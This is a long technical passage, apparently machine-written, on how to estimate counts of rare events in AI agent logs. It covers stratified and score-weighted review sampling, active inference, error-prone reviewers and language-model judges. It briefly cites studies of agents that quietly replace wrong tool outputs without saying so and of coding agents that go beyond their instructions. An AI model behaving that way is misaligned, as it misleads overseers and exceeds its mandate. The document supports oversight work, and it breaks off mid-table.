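Reviewing one more record in a stratum lowers the variance of the estimated event count by about N²S² ÷ n², where N is the number of records in the stratum, S is the standard deviation of their true labels, and n is the number reviewed. The total variance is lowest when this reduction is the same in every stratum, because otherwise moving a review to a stratum with a larger reduction would lower it further. The reductions are equal when n is proportional to N × S, a rule called Neyman allocation. *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference* (Skalnes and Oberst, 2026) cites a 1934 paper by Jerzy Neyman for it.

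For a yes/no label with event rate r, the standard deviation is √(r(1 − r)). In the worked population this gives:

| | Sessions | Event rate | Standard deviation | Size × standard deviation | Reviews out of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2,798 | 28.6% | 0.452 | 1,264 | 164 |
| Not flagged | 997,202 | 0.020% | 0.0142 | 14,121 | 1,836 |

The rule assigns 92% of the reviews to unflagged sessions, even though 80% of the events are in flagged ones, because there are 356 times as many unflagged sessions and the missed events among them are hard to find. An equal split of 1,000 and 1,000 would give a standard error of about 447, compared with 343 under the best split. Even under the best split, nearly all of the standard error comes from uncertainty about the missed events. Uncertainty about the flagged sessions alone would cause a standard error of only about 96.

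Post-stratifying a plain random sample gave a standard error of about 680. A plain random sample would need about 8,400 reviews to reduce the standard error to 343. At five minutes a session, using classifier scores to choose the records in advance saves more than 500 hours of reading.

A classifier that gives scores can do better, because the missed events are probably not spread evenly over the unflagged sessions. Suppose 20,000 sessions have scores just below the threshold and hold 180 of the 200 missed events. Neyman allocation across three strata then gives:

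| | Sessions | Events | Reviews out of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2,798 | 800 | 334 |
| Borderline | 20,000 | 180 | 499 |
| Low score | 977,202 | 20 | 1,167 |

The standard error falls to about 167, which a plain random sample would need about 34,600 reviews to match.

The benefit depends on how many of the missed events are in the borderline band. If the band held only 60 of them and the team kept the split above, the standard error would be about 352, slightly worse than with two strata. The estimate would still be correct on average.

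Neyman allocation requires the event rate in each stratum, which the team doesn't yet fully know, so it has to guess the rates or estimate them from a pilot. Reviewing 50 flagged sessions would turn up about 14 events, enough for a useful estimate. But reviewing 200 unflagged sessions would have only about a 4% chance of turning up any missed events. If the pilot found none and the team set that stratum's rate to zero, the formula would assign the stratum no reviews.

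A guess at the number of missed events is good enough. If the team guessed 800 missed events instead of 200, it would review 86 flagged sessions and 1,914 unflagged ones, with a standard error of about 349. If it guessed 50, it would review 304 and 1,696, again with a standard error of about 349. Guessing wrong by a factor of four in either direction increases the standard error by about 2%.

### Measuring sensitivity from the same reviews

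A stratified sample also gives estimates of how many events the classifier flagged and how many it missed. Dividing the first number by the sum of the two gives an estimate of the classifier's sensitivity.

Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026), in *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, did this for a detector of agent behaviour. Their agents solved arithmetic problems with a calculator that returned a wrong value in 15% of calls. Sometimes an agent replaced the wrong value without rerunning the calculation or mentioning a problem. A script flagged these "quiet replacements" using text patterns and the record of tool calls.

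Among the calculator errors whose effect the script could trace, it flagged 1,020 and left 2,148 unflagged. The team drew 30 from each group, shuffled them and hid the flags. Two annotators then judged each case, although both found some of the cases undecidable:

| | First annotator | Second annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged cases confirmed | 20 of 23 | 21 of 28 |
| Precision | 87% | 75% |
| Missed cases among the unflagged | 10 of 24 | 4 of 27 |
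| Estimated sensitivity | 50% | 71% |

(The count of four is the one that matches the published 71%.) For the first annotator, the flagged group contains an estimated 1,020 × 20/23 = 887 quiet replacements and the unflagged group 2,148 × 10/24 = 895. The sensitivity is 887 ÷ (887 + 895), or 50%. Of the 30 replacements this annotator found, 20 were in the flagged group, so ignoring the group sizes would have given 67%.

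Adeniji and colleagues publish intervals for precision but not for sensitivity. The delta method gives standard errors of about 6 and 10 percentage points for the two sensitivities, so their 95% intervals would be roughly 37% to 62% and 51% to 90%. The implied totals differ even more, at about 1,780 and 1,080 quiet replacements, compared with 1,020 flags. Much of that gap comes from a disagreement over the definition, because in eight of the first annotator's ten misses the agent had rerun the identical calculation.

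Reviewing 30 unflagged cases was enough to find misses because misses were common. The equal split was only about a tenth less precise than Neyman allocation, which would have put between 38 and 45 of the 60 reviews in the unflagged group. Misses are much rarer in the worked population, where only about one in 170 samples of 30 unflagged sessions would contain a missed event, so almost every such audit would report a sensitivity of 100%. Even with 1,836 unflagged reviews, about 69% of samples contain no missed event, and the usual interval then doesn't account for misses.

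### The best weight for a continuous score

Cutting a score into bands discards information, and a developer can instead give each record its own inclusion probability. The simplest way to draw such a sample is to decide on each record separately, as if by tossing a coin weighted to come up heads with probability π. This is called Poisson sampling. The variance of the Horvitz–Thompson estimate is then

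sum over all events of (1 ÷ π − 1)

The classifier's score may indicate how likely each record is to contain the event. If that probability is q, and π is the record's inclusion probability (the chance that it is selected for review), the record's expected contribution to the variance is q × (1 ÷ π − 1). A small increase in π lowers this contribution at a rate of q ÷ π². For a fixed number of reviews, the variance is lowest when q ÷ π² is the same for every record, so π should be proportional to √q. For example, a record with a 1% chance of containing the event should have one-tenth the inclusion probability of a record that is certain to contain it.

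Sampling in proportion to the event probability q itself is no better than ignoring the score. Under that plan π = n × q ÷ T, where n is the expected number of reviews and T the expected total, so q ÷ π equals T ÷ n for every record and adds up to N × T ÷ n over the log. Under uniform sampling π = n ÷ N, and the sum of q ÷ π is again N × T ÷ n. In the worked population, sampling in proportion to q would send about 1,600 reviews to flagged sessions and 400 to unflagged ones. The standard error would be about 707, the same as with no classifier, compared with about 348 under the square-root rule.

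The difference estimator combines this kind of sampling with predictions. It estimates the total by summing the predictions over the whole log, then adding each reviewed record's residual (its label minus its prediction) divided by its inclusion probability. The variance formula is the same, except that the squared residual replaces the label, so the best inclusion probability is proportional to the square root of the expected squared residual.

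If the prediction is the event probability q, the expected squared residual is q(1 − q), and its square root is the standard deviation in Neyman's rule. If the prediction is simply 1 for a flag and 0 otherwise, the expected squared residual is 1 − q for flagged records and q for the rest. The choice of prediction matters less once the sampling is good:

| Prediction subtracted | Standard error, uniform sampling | Standard error, best weights |
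|---|---|---|
| None | 707 | 348 |
| Each flag counted as a full event | 1,048 | 366 |
| The event rate of the record's group | 621 | 343 |

With the best weights, counting each flag as a full event does little harm, because reviewers read enough flagged sessions to measure how many flags are false. A developer counting rare events also loses very little by skipping the subtraction and using the plain weighted estimate.

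### Active statistical inference

In machine learning, *Active Statistical Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2024) develops the same combination under another name. It starts from prediction-powered inference and uses a model's uncertainty to choose which records people label. Zrnic and Candès prove the square-root rule for residuals and note that it can't be applied exactly, because the expected residual depends on unknown labels. In their experiments on opinion polls, census data and proteins, the method at best saved 80% or more of the labels needed for the same precision without machine learning.

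In practice, for yes/no labels, they set the inclusion probability in proportion to min(q, 1 − q), so records with a probability near one half are the most likely to be labelled. The prediction they subtract is the more likely answer, yes or no. This makes min(q, 1 − q) the expected squared residual, so their rule leaves out the square root. The omission has a mild effect when the probabilities in a survey lie between 10% and 50%, because the largest inclusion probability is then 5 times the smallest instead of 2.2 times. In the worked population, flagged sessions would be more than 1,400 times as likely to be included as unflagged ones, instead of 38 times. Both groups have event probabilities below one half, so the prediction is always "no" and the rule gives the plan above, with a standard error of about 707.

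Zrnic and Candès add a safeguard that largely repairs this. They mix the rule with uniform sampling,

π = (1 − τ) × active probability + τ × uniform probability

where τ is a number between 0 and 1. Any τ above zero keeps every inclusion probability above zero, even where the model is wrongly certain. With τ = 0.5, their default when no earlier labels are available, the standard error in the worked population is about 410. The best value is about 0.9, which gives 348. So a plan that is nine parts uniform and one part active has half the standard error of either plan alone.

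Teams that have no trained classifier yet can use another version of the method, which goes through the records in order and retrains the model as labels arrive. A record's inclusion probability and prediction may depend on everything labelled before it but not on its own label. This restriction keeps the estimate unbiased, and the standard interval remains valid if the model and the sampling rule eventually stabilize.

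A model's uncertainty often predicts its errors poorly, and language models in particular tend to be overconfident. In *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025) trained a classifier on too little data to predict which respondents to a post-election survey approved of a presidential candidate. Active sampling with its scores was less precise than uniform sampling, because a few respondents had extreme inclusion probabilities and the estimate depended heavily on whether they were drawn. The intervals still contained the true value about 90% of the time, as intended.

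To choose a better mixture, Li and colleagues define a path of sampling plans from the active plan to the uniform one, all with the same expected number of labels, and estimate which plan has the lowest variance. One of their paths is geometric, meaning that it multiplies powers of the two plans' probabilities instead of taking a weighted average. For rare events, the midpoint of the geometric path between min(q, 1 − q) and uniform is the square-root rule.

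To find the best point, the method fits a model of the squared error on earlier or held-out labels. Because that model may be wrong too, the method can also choose the point with the lowest worst-case variance over a range of possible mistakes, which moves the plan towards uniform sampling. According to the abstract, the resulting estimator is never worse than one based on uniform sampling. The theorem behind this claim applies to large samples and assumes that the fitted point converges to the best one, so it gives no guarantee to a team with two thousand labels and a handful of events.

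### Fixing the number of reviews

With Poisson sampling, the number of reviews is random. A plan for 2,000 reviews would usually produce between about 1,910 and 2,090, which is awkward for a team that has booked its reviewers' time. Skalnes and Oberst instead use conditional Poisson sampling, which fixes the number of reviews. This could be done by redrawing the whole sample until it contains exactly the intended number of records, with the selection probabilities adjusted so that each record keeps its planned inclusion probability, but a faster algorithm gives the same result.

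They prove that in large samples the variance is never higher than with Poisson sampling, whatever the inclusion probabilities. For a total, the reduction is

(sum of residual × (1 − π))² ÷ (sum of π × (1 − π))

with both sums taken over the whole log. The numerator is large when the residuals mostly have the same sign, because every extra record in the sample then pushes the estimate in the same direction. In one simulation with a biased predictor, fixing the sample size cut the typical error by 30%. With an unbiased predictor it made no significant difference.

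Fixing the number of records to review barely improves the precision of the estimate when events are rare. In the worked population, with the square-root rule and no prediction subtracted, it lowers the standard error from 348 to about 347. A developer counting rare events would fix the number to make the review easier to schedule, and simple random sampling within strata already fixes it.

The same experiments show that a misleading score can make estimates much less accurate. Skalnes and Oberst distorted a classifier's probabilities so that it predicted 65% approval of Donald Trump in the survey, when the true figure was 30%. When they used those probabilities for both the predictions and the sampling, the typical error was 86% larger than with a simple random sample of the same size. An income model trained on California overestimated average incomes in four other states by 8% to 29%,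 but using it to choose the sample still made the typical error 15% smaller than with simple random sampling. They recommend sampling by the model unless it is very biased, and add that a second, simpler model can set the inclusion probabilities, because it only has to indicate where the errors are likely to be large.

### Pinterest's daily measurements

The system that Dobi and colleagues describe has used this kind of sampling daily for over a year. Its records are pieces of social-media content, and prevalence is the share of views that went to policy-breaking items. A language model labels each sampled item, so the "review" is itself a classifier's output.

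Every item that someone viewed that day gets a weight:

weight = views^ν × (score^γ + ε)

The score comes from the models that Pinterest uses to enforce its policies. Items without a score get a substitute, such as the day's median, and a small constant ε keeps every inclusion probability above zero. The exponents ν and γ set how strongly the sample favours popular and suspicious items. With both at zero the sample is uniform, and with ν = 1 and γ = 0 it is weighted by views alone. Pinterest sets both to 1 in production.

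An item's chance of selection on each draw is its weight divided by the sum of all weights. Tens of millions of items may receive views in a day, so the system uses weighted reservoir sampling, which needs only one pass through the data. It draws a random number U between 0 and 1 for each item, computes −log(U) ÷ weight, and keeps the m items with the smallest results. Heavier items tend to have smaller results, so they are more likely to be kept. An item's inclusion probability is approximately 1 − exp(−weight × t), where t is the largest result kept. The system stores t so that analysts can calculate these probabilities later.

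This procedure never selects an item twice, but the paper presents the estimator for draws with replacement, where the algebra is simpler, and reports that the two give similar answers. The estimator is a ratio of two Hansen–Hurwitz estimates, one for views of violating content and one for all views:

prevalence = sum of (views × label ÷ p) ÷ sum of (views ÷ p)

Both sums run over the m draws, and p is again the chance of selection on one draw. With the production exponents, views cancel out of each term, so each draw is weighted in proportion to 1 ÷ (score + ε). A violating item with a score of 0.1 gets about nine times the weight of one with a score of 0.9.

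For the variance, each draw gets a residual e = views × (label − prevalence) ÷ p. The estimated variance is

sum of (e − average e)² ÷ [m(m − 1) × X²]

where X is the average of views ÷ p over the draws.

The system uses one sample for every breakdown. It stores each sampled item's views by country, section of the site and so on, and applies the same formula to any segment. The operator of a deployment log could do the same by storing each reviewed record's inclusion probability with its label. If every record counts once, the formula doesn't need view counts.

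### How far to tilt the sample

In production, adding the classifier score to the sampling weights multiplied the share of violating items in the sample by 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 in three policy areas, compared with sampling by views alone. The team's simulation shows that this share doesn't measure the estimate's precision.

The simulation has 300,000 items, of which 0.5% break the policy, and takes 10,000 draws in each of 500 trials:

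| γ | Positives in the sample | Width of 95% interval, relative to γ = 1 | Kish effective sample size ÷ draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 1.85 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.9% | 1 | 0.43 |
| 2 | Not reported | About 0.85 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 20% | 2.9 | About 0.01 |

Raising γ from 0 to 1 narrowed the interval by 46%. The most extreme tilt produced by far the most positives but also the widest interval, because a few low-scoring items with very large weights dominated each estimate.

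The best exponent depends on how the score relates to the event probability. In the simulated data, the odds that an item breaks the policy rise with the 4.5th power of score ÷ (1 − score). The square-root rule would use roughly half that power, which fits the good results near γ = 2. If the score were an accurate probability, the best exponent would be one half, and γ = 1 would do no better than leaving the score out. Dobi and colleagues advise trying several settings in a pilot and choosing the smallest γ that yields enough positives. A developer with a different classifier should run such a pilot before using Pinterest's exponent.

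The last column of the table comes from the survey statistician Leslie Kish. His effective sample size measures how unequal the weights are:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² ÷ (sum of squared weights)

A record's weight is how much it counts in the estimate. The formula gives the actual number of draws when all the weights are equal, and a number close to one when a single record has nearly all the weight. Pinterest shows this number on its dashboards as a warning sign.

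Kish's formula describes the loss of precision when the weights have nothing to do with the label, and good sampling by score makes them closely related. For the stratified plans in the worked population it points the wrong way:

| Plan for 2,000 reviews | Kish effective sample size | Random reviews needed for the same precision |
|---|---|---|
| Plain random sample | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Two strata | About 1,850 | About 8,400 |
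| Three strata | About 1,220 | About 34,600 |

The paper uses a rule of thumb that the interval's width is proportional to 1 ÷ √(effective sample size). By this rule, raising γ from 0 to 1 should have widened the simulated interval by about half, but the interval narrowed by almost half. The rule is useful for catching the collapse at γ = 4, but a team that used it to plan a sample size would collect many more labels than necessary.

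### When the score gets worse

A classifier used to choose the sample can become less accurate without biasing the estimate, because the weights depend on the probabilities the system actually used, not on how good the scores were. Dobi and colleagues tested this by making simulated scores worse at separating violating items from the rest. The intervals widened by 27% with moderate deterioration and 63% with severe deterioration, while the bias stayed below 0.3% of the true rate. The share of positives fell from 1.9% to 0.8%, but Kish's effective sample size hardly changed, which is why the dashboards also track the number of positives.

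This is an advantage over corrections based on sensitivity and specificity, where a change in the classifier shifts the estimate. But it applies only to changes in the score used to choose the records. If the language model that labels those records gets worse, the estimate becomes biased.

Pinterest checks the model's labels against majority votes of three people before a metric goes live. After that, human reviewers label a random part of each day's sample. Because these daily checks come from the same weighted draw, the team can use them to estimate error rates weighted by views. If popular items are harder to judge, error rates from an ordinary test set would be wrong for this metric.

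The published prevalence is normally uncorrected. The team applies the Rogan–Gladen correction in two situations:

- when the labeller's false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence
- when the measured gap between the model and human reviewers approaches the smallest change that the metric is supposed to detect

Leaving small errors uncorrected is reasonable, because correcting them adds the uncertainty of the measured error rates to the estimate. At the first threshold, false positives make up about 10% of the measured prevalence. If the labeller also misses 10% of violations, the two errors nearly cancel. If it misses almost none, the second condition applies sooner, because Pinterest's metrics are designed to detect weekly changes of about 5% to 6.5%. The classifier in the worked example, used as a labeller, would be far past the first threshold, since its false-positive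 rate is 71% of its flagged rate.

It is hard to know when a labeller's false-positive rate has crossed the critical threshold. For a measured prevalence of 0.1%, that threshold is 0.01%, or one error in 10,000 harmless items. People would have to check tens of thousands of items to measure a rate that low, although sampling by score reduces the number if most false positives have high scores.

One wrongly labelled item with many views and a low score may also change a day's estimate substantially. When a weekly figure jumps, the team reruns the labeller on the same items and sends the most influential positives to policy experts before accepting the change as real.

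Pinterest can afford up to 100,000 labels a day for a policy area because labeling with a language model costs about 5% as much as human review. A developer whose reviewers spend five minutes on each agent session can copy Pinterest's sampling, weights and stored probabilities, but can't collect as many labels. With 2,000 reviews and rare events, a few strata chosen in advance are easier to check than a continuous weight. In the worked example's population, the square-root rule applied to flags alone does no better than two strata.

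## Estimating when reviewers are few or make mistakes

The estimates in the last two sections assume that reviewers' labels are correct, and they need a couple of thousand reviews. Many teams have neither accurate reviewers nor that many reviews. Zhang and Martinez (2026), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, note that a large, representative and trustworthy labelled sample is often difficult or costly to get. Researchers with this problem use assumptions about the errors to compensate for scarce or unreliable labels, or they estimate a range instead of a single number.

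### What reviewer mistakes do to the total

As reviewers read more sessions, a design-based estimate approaches the total they would report if they read the whole log. Suppose they recognize every event but also mistakenly report an event in one of every 1,000 sessions that have none. The worked population has 997,002 unflagged sessions with no event, so these mistakes add about 997 false events and double the total. If the reviewers instead missed one event in ten, the total would fall by only 100. The usual standard error doesn't account for either kind of mistake, and reading more sessions only narrows the interval around the wrong total.

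Real reviewers can be much worse than this. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) reports error rates for three people who labelled 1,000 texts as toxic or not. Compared with expert-adjudicated labels, they wrongly marked 7%, 20% and 13% of the non-toxic texts as toxic. Borderline cases are probably far more common there than in a log of ordinary coding sessions, because toxicity is a vague category and 65% of the texts were toxic. Still, a team can't easily confirm that its reviewers' false-positive rate is as low as 0.1%, because measuring such a rate with a standard error of 0.05 percentage points takes about 4,000 known non-events.

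A second reviewer can save time by rereading only the unflagged sessions that the first reviewer marked "yes". In the two-strata plan from the previous section, reviewers read 1,836 unflagged sessions. At this error rate they would mark about two of them "yes", usually wrongly, and each "yes" adds 543 to the estimate. Rereading two sessions takes ten minutes, while rereading all 1,836 would take 153 hours. The team can mix in some sessions marked "no" so that the second reviewer can't tell what the first one decided.

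If the two reviewers make mistakes independently, both would say "yes" to only about one false event in the whole log. If the second repeats half of the first one's mistakes, both would say "yes" to about 500. Requiring two "yes" answers also loses some real events. If each reviewer independently recognizes 90% of real events, both would recognize only 81% of them.

### Majority votes and language models as reviewers

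A majority vote of three also works best when reviewers' mistakes are independent. If each reviewer mislabels one session in 1,000, two of the three would then wrongly agree on about three sessions per million. But people tend to misread the same records. In *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026), two annotators judged whether pairs of database entries described the same thing. Their consensus was right for every matching pair but only 82.7% of the others.

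Language models also make mistakes on the same texts. The toxicity data include labels from GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude-2, which wrongly flagged 13%, 15% and 14% of the non-toxic texts. If their errors were independent, all three would wrongly flag about 0.27% of those texts. According to figures that Chen and colleagues report, all three wrongly flagged 4.3%, 16 times as many. A majority vote of the three models would have a false-positive rate of 10.6%, only slightly lower than GPT-4's 13%.

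Some disagreements arise because the definition doesn't settle a case, and reviewers can mark those cases. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) have language-model judges decide whether coding agents went beyond their instructions and mark borderline verdicts as a "tough call". A team could do the same and publish its total with and without the tough calls.

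A language model can replace the reviewers. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) defends this choice by arguing that many slightly noisy labels are better than a very small, perfect set. Its language-model judge disagreed with human labels on 12.4% of 900 new texts. Using many noisy labels may be better for comparing models across many topics, but for estimating a total, it is better only if the wrong "yes" and wrong "no" labels roughly cancel out.

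The two kinds of labelling error did not balance in *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026). A panel of language models and the paper's author each checked 500 passages translated from Pali into English. The author marked 190 passages as containing an error, and the panel marked 287. The panel caught 97.4% of the author's errors, so it must also have marked about 102 of the 310 passages that the author accepted. For major errors alone, the counts were closer, at 117 and 91. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) recommends measuring each kind of labelling error separately on a labelled sample before using a language model as an annotator, because average accuracy can hide such an imbalance.

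### Latent-class models

A latent-class model can estimate the true rate without any reference labels. Several raters label each record, and the analyst estimates the true rate and the raters' error rates together from how often the labels agree. Dawid and Skene published the standard version in 1979. Their procedure starts with a guess at each record's true label, such as the majority vote. It uses the guesses to estimate the raters' error rates, uses the error rates to revise the guesses, and repeats until the estimates stop changing. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) lists later versions that also allow for some records being harder to label than others.

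The standard model assumes conditional independence, which means that among records with the event, one label gives no information about the next, and likewise among records without it. With N labels per record, the share of records that get k "yes" labels is then

C × [θ × Se^k × (1 − Se)^(N − k) + (1 − θ) × fp^k × (1 − fp)^(N − k)]

where θ is the true rate, Se the sensitivity, fp the false-positive rate and C the number of ways to choose k labels from N. Suppose the classifier in the worked example labels every session three times, with fresh and independent errors each time:

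| "Yes" labels | Sessions with the event | Sessions without it | All sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 512 | 0 | 512 |
| 2 | 384 | 12 | 396 |
| 1 | 96 | 5,970 | 6,066 |
| 0 | 8 | 993,018 | 993,026 |

The analyst sees only the last column. Its four numbers must add up to a million, so only three are free to vary, which matches the number of unknowns. If J is positive, the only solution is 1,000 events, a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 0.2%. Counting by majority vote would give 908 events.

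Now suppose that the classifier repeats its first label every time. The log then has 2,798 sessions with three "yes" labels and 997,202 with none. The model fits these numbers perfectly with an estimated error rate of zero and 2,798 events, which is the raw count.

### Ten labels from the same model

Real language models come close to repeating themselves. Zhang and Martinez had seven open-weight models judge whether answers to 250 reasoning questions agreed with a reference answer, ten times each under three prompts. In the easier set of 150 items, the correlation ρ between two labels of the same item ranged from 0.50 to 0.93. N labels with this correlation carry as much information as

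N ÷ [1 + (N − 1) × ρ]

independent labels, so the ten labels were worth between 1.07 and 1.81. However many times the model runs, the result can't exceed 1 ÷ ρ.

Zhang and Martinez fitted the standard latent-class model to 42 combinations of model, prompt and item set. Its 95% intervals for the false-positive rate never contained the rate computed from human labels. It also underestimated the sum of the two error rates every time, by a median of 31 percentage points.

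Their alternative is a beta-binomial model, which gives each item its own probability of getting a "yes". These probabilities vary around the sensitivity for items with the event and around the false-positive rate for the rest, and ρ controls how much they vary. Estimating ρ reliably requires at least five labels per item. On the easier set, this model's 95% intervals contained the true rate about 90% of the time, and its intervals for the false-positive rate contained the true value equally often. However, the false-positive intervals were about 12 times as wide as the standard model's, averaging 53 percentage points.

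The new model still needs a good classifier. Its estimates of the true rate were off by an average of 2.7 percentage points when J was above 0.8 and 33.5 points when J was below 0.2. If J is negative, the model swaps the two groups, because the labels alone don't show which group contains the events.

None of these tests involved rare events, since the lowest true rate was 24%. If the beta-binomial model described the worked population with ρ = 0.8, all ten labels would be "yes" for about 705 sessions with the event and 1,030 without it, so most sessions with a unanimous "yes" would not contain the event.

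Zhang and Martinez also compared their model with design-based estimates, using simulated data with 500 items, a true rate of 30% and ρ = 0.5. Each item had ten classifier labels, and a random 50 also had reference labels. The typical errors, in percentage points, were:

| Method | J = 0.75 | J = 0.20 | J = −0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta-binomial with the 50 reference labels | 3.7 | 6.4 | 5.9 |
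| Prediction-powered inference | 4.8 | 8.9 | 10.8 |
| The 50 reference labels alone | 6.8 | 6.5 | 6.3 |
| Beta-binomial without reference labels | 8.3 | 31.8 | 37.5 |
| Majority vote | 6.7 | 21.5 | 32.1 |

The beta-binomial model with reference labels did best throughout, and its intervals were as reliable as those from prediction-powered inference. But Zhang and Martinez acknowledge that they simulated the data from this model. They also used the version of prediction-powered inference that gives the classifier full weight, which makes estimates worse when the classifier is poor. With the two weaker classifiers, the 50 reference labels alone did almost as well as the model. Zhang and Martinez say that design-based methods need weaker assumptions for estimating a rate if a random labelled sample is available. When J is small, they recommend buying more reference labels instead of more classifier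 labels.

### Bounds from limits on the error rates

Partial identification means finding every true rate that fits the observed flags, given only limits on the classifier's errors. Without any limits, every rate from 0 to 100% fits. Chen and colleagues prove this by noting that the classifier might flag records with and without the event equally often. Assuming that it flags events at least as often as non-events doesn't help, because the two flagging rates could still be equal.

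Suppose instead that the sensitivity is at least a and the specificity at least b. The events alone then produce a flagged rate of at least a × θ, so the true rate can't exceed F ÷ a, where F is the flagged rate. The true rate is lowest when the classifier flags every event and as many non-events as b allows, which makes F equal to θ + (1 − θ) × (1 − b). Rearranging gives

(F + b − 1) ÷ b ≤ true rate ≤ F ÷ a

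with zero replacing a negative lower limit and 100% replacing an upper limit above it. For the worked population's flagged rate of 0.28%:

| Assumption | Lowest total | Highest total |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| Sensitivity at least 80%, false-positive rate at most 0.28% | 0 | 3,498 |
| Sensitivity at least 80%, false-positive rate at most 0.2% | 800 | 3,498 |
| Sensitivity at least 80%, false-positive rate 0.15% to 0.25% | 299 | 1,626 |

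If the false-positive rate could be anywhere from 0 to 0.28%, every flag could be false, so there may have been no events at all. Unlike confidence intervals, none of these ranges would narrow with a larger log.

In the toxicity data, GPT-4 flagged 56.2% of the texts, with a sensitivity of 79.5% and a specificity of 87.1%. Treating these two rates as minimums puts the toxic share between 49.7% and 70.7%, and the true share was 65%. Allowing for uncertainty in the measured rates widens the range to between 46.8% and 74.4%. Adding labels from the other two models, which were less accurate, didn't narrow the range. If the data had included only the number of "yes" votes for each text, the first range would have been 34.8% to 73.1%, which is a reason to keep each model's labels separately.

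The Rogan–Gladen correction would have given exactly 65% from the same figures. The bounds are less precise, but they remain valid if the classifier is more accurate on the log than it was in calibration. If it is less accurate, the bounds can be wrong too.

A team can also calculate the error rate at which its conclusion would fail. *Averaging Bias* (2026), a study of whether summaries are faithful to their sources, calculates such thresholds. Its conclusions hold on one benchmark if the judge mislabels fewer than 17.5% of sentences, and on another if the judge mislabels fewer than 32.2%. The researchers then checked sentences by hand and found that every judge's error rate was below its threshold. If the false-positive rate in the worked population is below 0.23%, that population contains at least 500 events.

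A few reviews can give a minimum number of events without any assumption about the classifier. If reviewers read 100 randomly chosen flagged sessions and find 29 events, then with 95% confidence the precision is at least about 21.5%, so the log contains at least 600 events.

### Constrained maximum likelihood

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) uses limits on the judge's error rates to improve a point estimate. Ordinary maximum likelihood combines a small set of records that have both human and judge labels with a much larger set that has only judge labels. The paper's method does the same but considers only error rates within chosen intervals.

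In the experiments, the intervals are 75% Bayesian credible intervals computed from the small labelled set. Each contains the error rate with 75% probability, assuming that all error rates were equally likely beforehand. The method assumes that both sets are independent random draws from the same traffic, that the human labels are correct, and that the judge has one sensitivity and one false-positive rate. A stratified version relaxes the last assumption by estimating the rates separately in bands of judge confidence, three by default.

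The two main tests used public datasets:

- On Jigsaw, a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity, the target was the error rate of a small Qwen classifier, with Llama 3.1 8B as the judge.
- On SafeRLHF, the target was the share of unsafe responses from the model Alpaca-7B, with Llama 3.3 70B as the judge.

The competing methods included ordinary maximum likelihood, the efficient estimator, and PPI++ with and without stratification. Constraints reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%. The stratified version reduced it by up to about 23% on Jigsaw and 30% on SafeRLHF, with the largest gains when labels were scarce. A 9% reduction is equivalent to having about 10% more labels, and a 30% reduction to having about 43% more.

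The constraints can also introduce bias. If they exclude the true error rates, adding labels doesn't remove the bias, and with enough labels ordinary maximum likelihood does better. Shen and colleagues show that when events are rare, errors in the assumed false-positive rate matter far more than errors in the assumed sensitivity, as they do for the Rogan–Gladen correction. Their theory covers only error rates fixed at single values, so the evidence for intervals estimated from the same labels is only experimental.

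For rare events, intervals from a small sample are too wide to help much. A random sample of 2,000 sessions from the population in the worked example contains about four false flags, which gives a 75% interval for the false-positive rate of roughly 0.13% to 0.38%. The flagged rate of 0.28% falls within that interval. If the sample contains two events and the classifier flagged both, the interval for sensitivity is 50% to 96%. Shen and colleagues warn about samples with so few events, and their synthetic tests used true rates of 40% to 60%.

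More precise limits would require information from outside the sample. If the team knew both error rates exactly, the standard error would fall to about 66. But a mistake of 0.05 percentage points in the false-positive rate would change the estimated total by about 620, almost as much as it changes the Rogan–Gladen estimate.

### When to buy a small random review

Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, compared two uses of human labels: measuring a judge's error rates and checking a random sample directly. Eight models answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, and each judged the other seven, making 56 pairs. The comparison favoured the judges by treating their labels as free and unlimited and by supplying right and wrong answers in the best proportions, but using a judge saved human labels in only six pairs. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's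 answers with 84% accuracy, yet a human label used to measure its errors was worth only a quarter as much as one used to check a random answer directly. On MMMU-Pro, which combines text and images, no judge saved any human labels.

Random selection makes a small review valuable. If reviewers read 2,000 of a log's 1,000,000 sessions and find two events, the labels alone show only that the log contains between 2 and 998,002 events. Choi and colleagues give the general formula for this range. The team can estimate a total of 1,000 only because it drew the 2,000 sessions at random.

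A latent-class model is a reasonable choice when J is large, events are common, and the raters make mistakes for different reasons, as a script, a language model and a person might. Ten runs of the same model don't meet that last condition. A latent-class model is also useful when the team needs a probability for each record. Constrained maximum likelihood suits common events and a small random labelled sample. If nobody is allowed to read the log, bounds may be the only option, and the limit on the false-positive rate should come from non-events that a script can verify.

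Assuming a minimum sensitivity can also save a lot of reading. In the worked population, assuming a sensitivity of at least 80% limits the total to 3,498. Without that assumption, reviewers could reach a similar limit by reading 100 flagged sessions and about 1,200 unflagged ones, if they found no events among the unflagged sessions. That happens nearly four times in five. The assumption therefore saves about 110 hours. It is worth making if the team measured sensitivity on events collected independently of the classifier, but not if the classifier's flags helped to find them.

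## How rare and clustered events affect the uncertainty

The hardest part of counting very rare events is estimating how many the classifier missed. In the two-strata design for the worked population, the 1,836 unflagged reviews contain only 0.37 missed events on average, and about 69% of samples contain none.

### When reviewers find no missed events

A sample without missed events gives an estimate that comes entirely from the flagged sessions. Reviewers typically find 47 events among the 164 flagged reviews, which scales up to about 800. The reported standard error is only 96, because it leaves out the uncertainty about misses. The usual 95% interval then runs from about 610 to 990 and misses the true total of 1,000. Each missed event that reviewers do find adds about 543 to the estimate:

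| Missed events found | Share of samples | Typical estimate | Usual 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
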